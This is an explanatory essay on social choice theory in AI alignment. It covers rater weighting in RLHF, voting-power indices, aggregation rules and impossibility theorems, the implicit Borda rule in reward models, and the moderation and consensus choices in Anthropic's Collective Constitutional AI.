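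RLHF usually records even less, because raters only pick the better of two responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that populations with different total welfare can produce identical comparison data. With one comparison per person, for instance, an indifferent public looks the same as a public split evenly between strong opposing preferences, since each response wins half the time. They describe ways to learn more, such as asking each person for two comparisons or timing their answers, but these still rely on assumptions about how feelings turn into choices. A common model assumes that people who nearly always pick the same kind of response have strong preferences and that people who waver have weak ones, so it would give too much weight to someone who is decisive by temperament but cares little.

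### Weights in the training data

AI training often gives people different weights without anyone discussing why. If a reward model learns equally from every comparison, each rater's weight is the number of comparisons they supply. If two raters supply 100 comparisons each and eight others supply 10 each, the first two account for 71% of the 280 comparisons.

Raters' scoring habits can have the same effect. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored several chatbot responses at a time, and turned every pair of unequal scores into a comparison. So someone who gives four responses four different scores supplies six comparisons, someone who scores them 80, 80, 80 and 20 supplies three, and someone who gives all four the same score supplies none.

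Sana and colleagues correct for this by averaging within each person before combining people, which they describe as "one person, one voice". Training then minimises

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Lᵢ is the model's average error on person i's comparisons and wᵢ is that person's weight. The designer can set every wᵢ to 1 or use the weights to correct the sample. The averaging need not change much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives one of its summary statistics both per comparison and per annotator, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports a difference of less than one point in each category. The difference will be larger where prolific raters hold unusual views.

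Recruitment affects weights before any formula does. If a tenth of the raters come from some group, that group starts with a tenth of the weight, and no formula can give weight to a group with no raters. Some designers also screen raters by testing them against "gold-standard" labels, and anyone rejected for disagreeing with those labels has a weight of zero. Such tests make sense if the raters' job is to reproduce the designers' own judgements, but according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, they are out of place where raters are supposed to represent the public.

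Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing representative samples, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives. People could also delegate their say to someone they trust, which would make the weights unequal by consent. For example, a person chosen by 30 others would have a weight of 31.

### When a vote has no power

A voter's weight can differ greatly from the voter's power to change a result. The lawyer John Banzhaf made this point in his 1965 paper "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", which analysed the board that governed Nassau County, New York. In one version of the board, six members held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 of the 30 to pass. Any two of the three large members have at least 16 votes, while one large member and all three small members have at most 14. A measure therefore passes only if at least two large members support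 it, and the small members can never change the outcome.

The Banzhaf index measures power by counting critical votes. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without that member. On this board, a large member is critical when exactly one of the other two large members is in the group. There are two ways to choose that other member and eight possible combinations of small members, so each large member is critical in 16 groups. The three large members are critical 48 times in total, and dividing each member's count by 48 gives the index.

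| Votes held | Share of votes | Times critical | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 16 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 30% | 16 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 23% | 16 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3% | 0 | 0 |

The member with 7 votes has as much power as the members with 9, while the member with 3 has none. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), New York's highest court adopted Banzhaf's standard, which is a legislator's ability to affect whether a measure passes. Nassau County kept weighted voting for decades and faced further lawsuits, including the Second Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984). After a court ruled the board unconstitutional, an elected county legislature replaced it in 1996.

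### Blocs of different sizes

The same problem would arise if an AI company consulted one panel per country and let each panel cast a single bloc vote. The psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that, for people to have equal influence under bloc voting, each country's power over the final result should be proportional to the square root of its population, rather than to the population itself. In a country with 2j + 1 voters, one person's vote is decisive only if the other 2j split evenly. If everyone votes independently and is equally likely to choose either side, the probability of an even split is about 1/√(πj). A voter in a country 100 times as large is therefore a tenth as likely to be decisive at home, so the larger country needs ten times as much power for voters in both countries to have equal influence on the final result.

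Square-root weights do not guarantee the voting powers that Penrose's rule requires. Suppose four countries have 100, 25, 16 and 9 million people. If votes are proportional to population, the largest country has two thirds of them and decides everything. Square-root weights of 10, 5, 4 and 3 add up to 22, so a majority needs 12. The largest country then wins with any one partner and loses if the other three unite. Its Banzhaf index is 1/2, and each of the others has 1/6, even though one of them has nearly three times as many people as another. To satisfy Penrose's rule, the designer would have to adjust the weights and the quota together.

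Penrose's argument depends on how people disagree. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, extend it from yes-or-no votes to choices along a range and reach the same square-root rule if all voters' preferences are independent and follow the same distribution. But if opinion divides along national lines, their analysis quickly favours weights proportional to population. A delegate then speaks for people who largely agree, instead of for the narrow winner of a divided country. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi likewise object in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* to treating real voters as if they voted at random. (The Nassau result survives this objection, because the small members are powerless however anyone votes.)

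Governments have fought over the choice of weights. In 2007, Poland lobbied for square-root weights in the Council of the European Union, as Maaser and Napel recount in another paper. For an AI company, it would matter whether people disagree mainly within countries or between them, and this could vary between questions about the assistant.

### From a share of the raters to model behaviour

A large share of the raters can also have no influence on how a model behaves. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups that prefer different responses to the same prompt. If one group makes up slightly more than half the raters, RLHF in its basic form trains the model to give that group's response every time, even if the other group has 49.9% of the weight.

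Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which reduces this effect. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the size of the reduction. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response X to response Y, and the starting model gives each equally often. After idealised training, the odds of X are (60/40)^β, where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If β is 1, the model gives X 60% of the time, in line with the raters. If β is 10, it gives X 98% of the time. An engineer who adjusts the penalty to improve the model's writing would also change how much influence the other 40% have.

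Kim and colleagues propose training models to give each response roughly in proportion to the number of people who rank it first. Those numbers can't be determined from comparisons alone, so the method estimates an upper limit on each one from the response's worst head-to-head result. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the films standard RLHF recommended beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but some groups' favourites were never recommended. The proportional method's recommendations beat a random film only 60% of the time, but every group's favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share. The same kind of trade-off appeared when a small language model was fine-tuned on invented colour preferences.

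Changing the raters has had modest effects so far. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. They then fine-tuned separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and pooled the results across seven base models. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points, and using White instead of Black participants' ratings raised them by slightly less. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. These figures come from replacing one group entirely with another. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, raising liberals from 50% to 60% of the raters would raise emotional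 awareness scores by only about half a point. People within each group also disagreed considerably, which may be why switching groups had such a small effect.

How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 24 points compared with the original model, while keeping only the majority's verdict on each response reduced it by 16. A majority verdict gives outvoted raters no weight. It also leaves the model with fewer ratings to learn from, but that can't explain the whole difference, because averaging the ratings left just as few and still reduced toxicity by 23 points.

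Sana and colleagues tried to make PRISM's 1,394 raters more representative of American adults. They used a lottery to draw a panel of 145 that matched the adult population on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. They trained one model on data from the panel alone and another on data from all the raters, each weighted by their chance of selection for the panel. An AI judge compared the models' answers using 75 principles that other researchers had gathered from the American public. At the largest model size, 8 billion parameters, the reweighted version beat the version trained on unweighted data 52.0% of the time, and the panel version beat it 61.8% of the time.

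Representativeness may not explain the whole improvement. Panel training and reweighting have the same objective when averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw, but the researchers trained on only one panel. The panel's advantage was larger than reweighting's, and the difference may have come partly from chance in the lottery or from repeated training on a small dataset. The panel kept its lead when the researchers shortened its training, but they did not try other panels. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. Reweighting also gave prolific and occasional raters equal influence, so its smaller advantage may not come from the demographic weights alone.

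### The case for equal weights

Weighting everyone equally is the default that needs the least justification. Any other scheme has to tell some people that their interests, feelings or judgement count for less than someone else's, usually on disputable evidence. It also lets the designer choose whichever measure of stakes or expertise favours a preferred result. With equal weights, participants can check the rule without trusting the designer's view of anyone's life. Even Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes where stakes are roughly equal, and a designer who cannot tell whose stakes are larger has little basis for weighting votes unequally. Corrections for a skewed sample fit this default because they try to recover the result that equal votes from the whole population would have produced.

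This defence is weakest where the difference in stakes is obvious. Suppose an assistant can either describe images in detail or keep its answers short, and 95 sighted users mildly prefer short answers while five blind users need the descriptions. With equal votes, the blind users lose, and they may lose again on every similar question. The designer could give them more weight or guarantee the descriptions without a vote. Either choice departs from equal votes, but for a reason the sighted majority could probably accept.

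## How does the aggregation rule change the result?

Once the franchise and weights are fixed, someone still has to choose the aggregation rule. With two options, majority rule is the obvious choice, and May's theorem of 1952 formally supports it. With three or more options, familiar rules can produce different results from the same votes, as they did with the town's 100 ballots.

Suppose 55 residents rank five policies for the town's assistant, from best to worst.

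| Residents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 18 | A D E C B |
| 12 | B E D C A |
| 10 | C B E D A |
| 9 | D C E B A |
| 4 | E B D C A |
| 2 | E C D B A |

Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins. A has 18, B has 12, C has 10, D has 9 and E has 6, so the town adopts A, even though the other 37 residents all rank it last.

A runoff keeps the two options with the most first choices and compares them on every ballot. B beats A by 37 to 18.

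Successive elimination, often called instant runoff, removes the option with the fewest first choices, transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next remaining choice, and repeats. E goes out first, and its ballots bring B to 16 and C to 12. D is now last with 9, and its ballots bring C to 21. B goes out next, and C beats A by 37 to 18.

On each ballot, the Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so first place is worth four points here and last place is worth none. D gets 18×3 + 12×2 + 10×1 + 9×4 + 4×2 + 2×2 = 136 points. E gets 134, C 107, B 101 and A 72, so D wins.

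Pairwise majority, the Marquis de Condorcet's method, elects the option that beats every other option head to head. E beats A by 37 to 18, B by 33 to 22, C by 36 to 19 and D by 28 to 27, so E wins. Successive elimination removed E first, although every resident ranks it in the top three. The pairwise contests rank the options E, D, C, B, A, the reverse of their order by number of first choices.

The example probably comes from the mathematician Joseph Malkevitch. Malkevitch (2022) works through it in *Making Voting Equitable* without naming an inventor. John Allen Paulos used the same ballots in his Deseret News article *which demo won depends on method*, and said he had drawn on work by Malkevitch and William F. Lucas. Paulos turned the options into candidates for the 1992 Democratic presidential nomination, and had each campaign argue for the rule under which its own candidate won. Each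 campaign could make a plausible case because, as the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* observes, every one of these rules has an appealing explanation. But the profile was built to produce five winners, and real electorates seldom divide this way.

### What the impossibility theorems show

The designer has to choose an aggregation rule because no rule is clearly better than all the others. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship meets three reasonable conditions. In a dictatorship, one voter's preference for X over Y always becomes the collective preference, whatever everyone else wants. The first condition is that the rule turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a single collective ranking. The second is that if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y. The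 third, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.

Practical rules usually give up independence. If the town removes C from the 55 ballots and repeats the Borda count, E gets 98 points and D gets 93. The winner changes from D to E, even though C was not going to win and nobody has changed their mind about D and E. A designer who uses the Borda count and controls the agenda can change the result by adding or dropping a losing option.

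The dictator in Arrow's theorem is one of the voters, not the designer, and the Borda count has no dictator. So the theorem does not mean, as people sometimes think, that someone always rules whatever the procedure. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule based on rankings must relax independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes, and that many rules do so. The designer therefore has a real choice, but the theorem does not show how often the available rules disagree, or whether anyone could predict which rule would favour which option.

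Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that use ratings, although those rules need some way to compare strength of feeling between people. It also does not apply if the possible combinations of people's rankings are restricted enough. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as from least to most cautious, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. With an odd number of voters, pairwise majority then always gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions.

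In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result about honesty. It applies to rules that use rankings to pick a single winner without chance, where at least three options can win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, there is some profile in which a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. In the Borda count above, one of the 12 residents who rank B E D C A could submit E B C A D instead. That would raise E to 135 points and lower D to 134, so E would win instead of D, which this resident prefers.

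This opportunity belongs to voters, and the theorem does not directly address designers. It also doesn't show that such profiles are common, or that voters would know enough to exploit them. Still, it means a designer cannot settle the choice by looking for a non-dictatorial rule under which honesty is always a voter's best strategy. The median of several evaluators' ratings is an exception only under the assumption that each evaluator wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating.

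### The order of the votes

Pairwise majority produced a clear winner from the 55 ballots, but it doesn't always. Suppose a panel of three decides how an assistant should answer questions about an election. The assistant could give only facts (Facts), set out each side's arguments (Views) or refuse (Decline).

| Panel member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts | Views | Decline |
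| 2 | Views | Decline | Facts |
| 3 | Decline | Facts | Views |

Facts beats Views by two votes to one, Views beats Decline, and Decline beats Facts. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. A chair who wants Decline can start with Facts against Views. Facts wins the first vote and then loses to Decline.

Members who look ahead would vote differently. They would see that Facts would lose to Decline in the second vote and that Views would beat Decline, so the first vote is in effect a choice between Decline and Views. Two of the three members prefer Views, so Views wins. But the chair can still get any of the three results by changing the order of the votes, provided the chair knows whether the members are looking ahead.

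The designer still has discretion if the votes are not held in sequence, because someone must choose how to break the cycle. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs rule ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, and elects B. On the same ballots, successive elimination elects A, and the Borda count elects C by one point.

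The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 how much an agenda can change a group's decision when the options vary in more than one respect. Suppose the company must set how often its assistant warns users about risks and how long its answers are, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Three voters, P, Q and R, have ideal settings of (40, 40), (50, 40) and (40, 50), and each votes for whichever proposal is closer to their ideal. The current setting is (43, 43), and the designer offers three proposals in turn.

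| Proposal | Distance from P's ideal | Distance from Q's ideal | Distance from R's ideal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (43, 43), current setting | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| (43, 38) | 3.6 | 7.3 | 12.4 | P and Q |
| (51, 47) | 13.0 | 7.1 | 11.4 | Q and R |
| (30, 47) | 12.2 | 21.2 | 10.4 | P and R |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one. After three votes, all three voters are further from their ideals than they were at the start. Each new proposal is almost directly across the line between two voters' ideals from the previous one, so it is slightly better for both of them and often much worse for the third. McKelvey proved that when every proposal loses to some other, a series of majority votes like this can lead from any point to any other. With two or more dimensions, an unbeatable proposal exists only if the voters' ideals happen to balance around it.

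To do this in practice, a designer would have to know everyone's ideal, write every proposal and decide when to stop, and the voters would have to judge each vote on its own. Later work found that voters who look ahead confine the agenda-setter to a smaller set of outcomes. If there is only one dimension to settle, no proposal can beat the median voter's ideal, so the agenda-setter can't lead the group away from it. A company that repeatedly asked a panel to choose between the current rule and the company's latest redraft would come closest to McKelvey's case. If people instead judge a fixed list of statements at once, the designer still chooses the list but can't lead them from one statement to the next.

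### The rule inside preference training

Raters in RLHF never agree on a collective ranking, but fitting a reward model produces one. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a score r(y) and predicts that a rater will prefer y to z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

In the ideal case, training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the responses it could be compared with, equals its actual average win rate. If every pair comes up equally often, the actual rate is the response's Borda score divided by the number of comparisons it appears in, because each Borda point is one rater preferring it to another response. A higher score r(y) always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count.

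Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied this result to RLHF in 2023 in their work on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as differences in their values. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any score to each response, so it describes what training tends towards rather than what any particular model does.

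If the 55 residents compared responses A to E in this way, D would win 61.8% of its comparisons and E 60.9%, so D would get the highest reward. But many developers first replace the raters' separate choices on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. E wins four contests and D wins three, so an engineer who merged the labels to remove noise would also change the winning response from D to E.

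Under the Borda count, a response can win by doing well against many alternatives, even if a rival beats it in a direct contest. Supporters see this as a way to find compromises, while critics complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

A Borda-like rule also gives influence to whoever generates the responses. Suppose the model produces a paraphrase of B, and every resident ranks it right next to the original. The 29 residents who prefer D to B give D another point each, and the 33 who prefer E to B do the same for E. E now leads by 167 to 165, although the paraphrase added no new idea. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so the answers a model tends to rephrase can affect which one wins. Procaccia and colleagues proposed a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, and proved that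 near-copies then have little effect. But someone must decide how to measure similarity, and a computed measure may rate two answers as very similar even if they differ only in the word "not".

A more basic failure is that a reward model can score one response above another even though every rater prefers the second, as Ge and colleagues proved in 2024. This can happen because real reward models cannot set each response's score independently. They have to score responses that no rater has seen, so they calculate every score from features of the text, using the same parameters.

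An invented example shows how sharing parameters can cause this. Suppose a reward model has one weight for accuracy and one for formality. In the first comparison, one answer is 10 points more formal and one point more accurate than the other. In the second, one answer is two points more formal but one point less accurate. Both times, 80% of raters choose the more formal answer. In a third comparison, the answers differ only in accuracy, by a tenth of a point, and everyone chooses the more accurate one. With a weight on formality alone, the model would predict a much bigger majority in the first comparison than in the second. A negative weight on accuracy brings the two predictions closer together. The best-fitting weights are about +0.2 for formality and −0.7 for accuracy, so in the third comparison the model gives the higher reward to the answer nobody chose.

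Ge and colleagues' proof covers Bradley–Terry and a broad family of other training objectives, but only for models that, like this one, add up fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended it to some richer models. Both results show that a model can fail this test of unanimity even when it is trained on every rater's preference on every pair of responses, but they don't show how often this happens. Every standard voting rule passes the test, so a designer who picks a sound voting rule may lose its guarantees when a neural network approximates it.

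### How much welfare can be lost?

Comparisons don't record how much people care, so a rule that follows them can select a response with lower average welfare. Suppose response X is worth 1 to a tenth of users and nothing to the rest, while Y is worth 0.05 to the other nine tenths and nothing to the first group. Average welfare is 0.10 under X and 0.045 under Y. If people choose between two responses with probability σ(10 × the difference in value), the first group almost always picks X and the others pick Y 62% of the time. Y therefore wins 56% of all comparisons, and selecting it loses more than half of the available welfare.

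Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how bad this can get. They measure a rule by its distortion, which is the best possible average welfare divided by the average welfare the rule achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. They assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1, and that people choose as in the example, with a number η in place of the 10. The larger η is, the more reliably people's choices follow even small differences in value.

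When η is large and nothing holds the model close to its starting point, the distortion of RLHF is at least about η and at most some multiple of η². If each rater contributes a single comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. It uses no reward model and trains towards a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. For the panel's cycle, that mix gives each of the three answers a third of the time, and for the 55 residents it always gives E.

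This is a good argument for Nash learning over standard RLHF, because it doesn't depend on which response anyone wants to win. But it only compares worst cases. In the example of X and Y, Nash learning would also choose Y, because Y wins the only comparison. The argument also assumes average welfare is the right goal, and someone who cared more about the worst-off users might rank the methods differently.

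### What axioms can settle

Conitzer and colleagues see results like these as a reason to use social choice theory when designing AI training. They expect a principled process with diverse input to be fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. They admit that collective choices can be inconsistent, but argue that social choice theory offers tools for avoiding the problems it reveals. Its main tool is the axiom, a condition that a rule should meet on every profile. The table applies five common axioms to the rules from the 55-voter example, using ranked pairs as a version of pairwise majority that also works when there is a cycle.

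| Condition | Plurality (A) | Runoff (B) | Successive elimination (C) | Borda (D) | Ranked pairs (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never elects an option that loses every pairwise contest | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always elects an option that wins every pairwise contest | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Moving the winner up a ballot never makes it lose | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Near-copies of one option do not affect the others' chances | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
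| Voting never gets a voter a worse result than abstaining | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The runoff meets only one of these conditions, and successive elimination meets that one too, so a designer would need some other reason to prefer the runoff. Plurality is hard to defend to the 37 residents who ranked its winner last.

But no rule meets all five. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, any rule that always elects the option that wins every pairwise contest, when one exists, must sometimes give people a worse result for voting than for abstaining. A designer who cares most about pairwise contests and near-copies could choose ranked pairs, which elects E. A designer who insists that voting must never leave a voter worse off could choose the Borda count, which elects D. The designer still has discretion, but has to defend the choice with a principle that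 applies to every future profile, including those where it produces a result the designer dislikes.

Baum and Slavkovik side with Seth Baum against Conitzer and colleagues because they regard the choice of rule as a moral decision. But a designer can use axioms to compare rules and still accept that someone has to decide which axioms matter. Baum and Slavkovik's distinction between three kinds of aggregation, which alignment work tends to conflate, is more useful.

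A moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous Vietnam War image of a naked, injured child, can involve three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation weighs the considerations for and against an option, such as the child's dignity and the picture's historical importance. Uncertainty aggregation combines judgements across possibilities, for example when it is unclear whether children will see the post or which moral theory is right. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people.

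In ordinary preference training, one click can involve all three. One rater may vote to remove the photograph because they think the audience is young, and another because they think dignity matters more than history. More information about the audience could settle a disagreement over the first reason but not the second. A reward model fitted to their clicks treats both raters the same, as would even a voting rule that met every condition in the table.

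Baum and Slavkovik consider the axioms of resistance to near-copies and to strategic voting relatively uncontroversial, although Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem means that designers can rarely make a rule fully resistant to strategic voting. They are more doubtful about anonymity, the condition that it should not matter who casts which vote, because some people have a special claim on some questions. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that certain matters should be left to the individual, and proved that even a minimal version of this demand can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block it. Under any voting rule, a vote among all the phone's users would be the wrong way to settle that.

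## What did Anthropic decide when it asked the public for rules?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked roughly a thousand Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Anthropic's employees had already put together a constitution for the company's own chatbot, Claude. The researchers trained one model on the public's list of principles and another on the company's, then compared the two. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

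The organisers of the experiment wrote down what they decided, which makes it a good test of the designer's discretion. Anthropic's October 2023 post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists their judgement calls, often with the alternative they rejected. A 2024 paper of the same name, by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, gives a fuller account with the complete lists of statements and principles. Many of the choices were editorial decisions, meaning judgements about wording, inclusion, merging or cut-offs that change the rules that result from people's input.

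### Who took part

The organisers chose a representative sample of American adults because it seemed a reasonable and manageable first step, and because several of them lived in the United States and knew it well. They had also considered finding participants through social media advertisements, opinion pieces or their own networks, or starting with groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning and asking members to bring in others. A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 people to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers could not include race because they depended on the company's demographic tracking tools.

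Letting people from only one country vote may have affected the rules. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The organisers asked participants to vote on a statement that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives, but the public constitution contains no such principle. It might have if people in countries such as Nigeria or Indonesia had also voted.

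People could join only if they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and submitted spam or off-topic statements, and attempts to teach them about the subject had not solved the problem. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But that leaves a large share who had not, and the filter probably excluded them, along with everyone who had heard of it but hadn't both read and talked about it. The sample could therefore match the country's ages and incomes and still consist of people who follow AI news.

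### What people could vote on

Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain its methods in *Polis* and report that people in Taiwan used it to debate the regulation of Uber and Airbnb. The organisers chose Polis because both organisations had worked with its team before. They did not study the alternatives systematically, but they argued about one, All Our Ideas, until the launch and built a prototype that they dropped at the last minute.

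All Our Ideas shows people two statements and asks which they prefer. Small and colleagues, who develop Polis, consider this approach ideal when people broadly agree with the ideas but have different priorities. That turned out to be the case here, since participants agreed with most of the statements. Polis could show that people wanted the chatbot to be both honest and friendly, but not which they would give up first.

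The organisers supplied 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable statement looked like. In a pilot without them, participants had often proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Seven drew on Anthropic's constitution. Others were meant to widen the range of views, such as one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive. The organisers thought the seeds were unlikely to have made much difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them than participants' own statements.

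The published lists give some reason to doubt this. Five of the seven seeds based on Anthropic's constitution reached the public constitution, either alone or merged with participants' statements, as did four of the other 14 seeds. One seed began as Anthropic's principle "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." The organisers reworded it as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive", and participants approved it. The organisers then turned it back into a principle with the exact original wording. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the two constitutions together, and its first example of a similarity is a principle about human rights that also started as a seed.

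However, the seeds succeeded about as often as the full set of statements that survived moderation. Nine of the 21 seeds succeeded, compared with roughly two in five statements overall. Participants could reject the seeds, and they might have proposed many of the same ideas themselves. The seeds' main advantage was that they did not have to get past the moderators.

CIP alone moderated the submissions, using criteria the organisers had set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, too badly phrased to understand, technically infeasible, or about product features rather than values. Where possible, it reworded statements instead of deleting them, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." Moderation reduced 1,127 submissions to 275.

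Many of the 852 removed submissions may have been repeats or noise, but Huang and colleagues do not say how many they removed under each criterion, and some of the examples they give were serious proposals. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. But whether an AI should inform on its users is a question about values, and it matters in practice once a model can send emails. Anthropic concedes that reasonable people can disagree with these decisions.

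### Agreement across groups

The organisers then had to decide which of the 275 statements had enough support. They used group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the rates of agreement across opinion groups, so dissent in one group lowers a statement's score. Counting "agree" votes would have been simplest, but it could have let a large group outvote a small one on every statement.

Polis finds the groups from the votes alone. It records each person's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the rows to points on a two-dimensional map and looks for clusters. It tries two to five clusters and keeps the number that best separates people who vote differently. In this experiment it found two groups. The average participant voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 statements, so averages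 filled more than four fifths of the table used to find them.

The score for a statement s is

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every group g,

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with s. Polis estimates this as (1 + A)/(2 + N), where A is the number of people in the group who agreed and N is the number who voted, including those who passed. Suppose 100 people in a group vote, of whom 80 agree and 20 pass. The estimate is 81/102, or 0.79, exactly as if the 20 had disagreed. If both groups voted this way, the score would be 0.63, which was too low to get into the constitution, even though nobody had opposed the statement.

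Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to pass. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. A statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one has 90% support overall, but it scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and fails. A statement backed by 86% of each group has less support overall, but it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and passes.

The score doesn't weight groups by size. In this example, one vote changes the smaller group's rate four times as much as the larger group's. This helps protect minorities, but it also makes the result depend on how many groups the algorithm finds. The table shows what would happen to the two statements if one group split and each part kept voting at the original group's rate.

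| Groups | 95% and 70% support | 86% support everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.665 | 0.740 |
| Smaller group splits into two | 0.466 | 0.636 |
| Larger group splits into two | 0.632 | 0.636 |
| Larger group splits into three | 0.600 | 0.547 |

Adding a third group lowers every score unless its members agree unanimously. With the cut-off fixed at 0.723, a statement with equal support in every group needs about 90% in each of three groups, compared with 85% in each of two. A designer who adjusts the cut-off to admit a fixed number of statements can offset the general fall in scores, but not the changes in ranking. When the larger group splits into three, its support counts three times and the first statement overtakes the second, even though no one has changed a vote.

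*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right. No group's rate can exceed 1, so a statement with a score of 0.723 must have at least 72.3% support in every group. A group that Polis recognises can therefore block a principle that most participants want, but it cannot get its own principle adopted against the other group's wishes. People who are too few or too scattered to form a group cannot block a principle this way. Blind participants, for example, might vote like everyone else on most statements and disagree only about image descriptions, so Polis would probably not put them in a group of their own.

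### Why the cut-off was 0.723

The organisers split Anthropic's constitution into distinct ideas and counted 95. They then split the public statements in the same way and took those with the highest scores until they also had 95 ideas. The last statements included scored about 0.723, so that became the cutoff.

Huang and colleagues explain that they had not modified the training algorithms and expected them to work best on a document similar in length and density to Anthropic's constitution. Matching the two constitutions also made the models easier to compare. They also considered using other thresholds or matching the number of principles, which was 58 in Anthropic's constitution. A third option was to keep every statement and use its score to set how often it appeared in training. They found no "true" reference point for choosing among these options.

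Many statements scored close to the cut-off. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96 with a median of 0.70, so a threshold only 0.023 lower would have admitted half of all the statements. The scores were also imprecise. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or at most about 139 per statement on average. If 85% of each group truly supported a statement and 70 people in each group voted on it, chance alone would change its score by more than 0.05 about one time in three. Whether a statement near the cut-off got into the constitution therefore depended partly on chance.

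Participants gave little support to most of the rejected statements that the organisers published as examples. These were that AI should not give advice, should have emotion, should be an ordained minister, and should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two other statements failed because the groups disagreed. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues call these "conflicting public statements", but the organisers had written both as seed statements.

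Leaving out both statements did not make the model neutral between them. If a user asked whether a city should force people out of their homes to build a flood barrier, the public constitution would give the model no direct guidance, so its response would depend on the constitution's other principles and the rest of its training.

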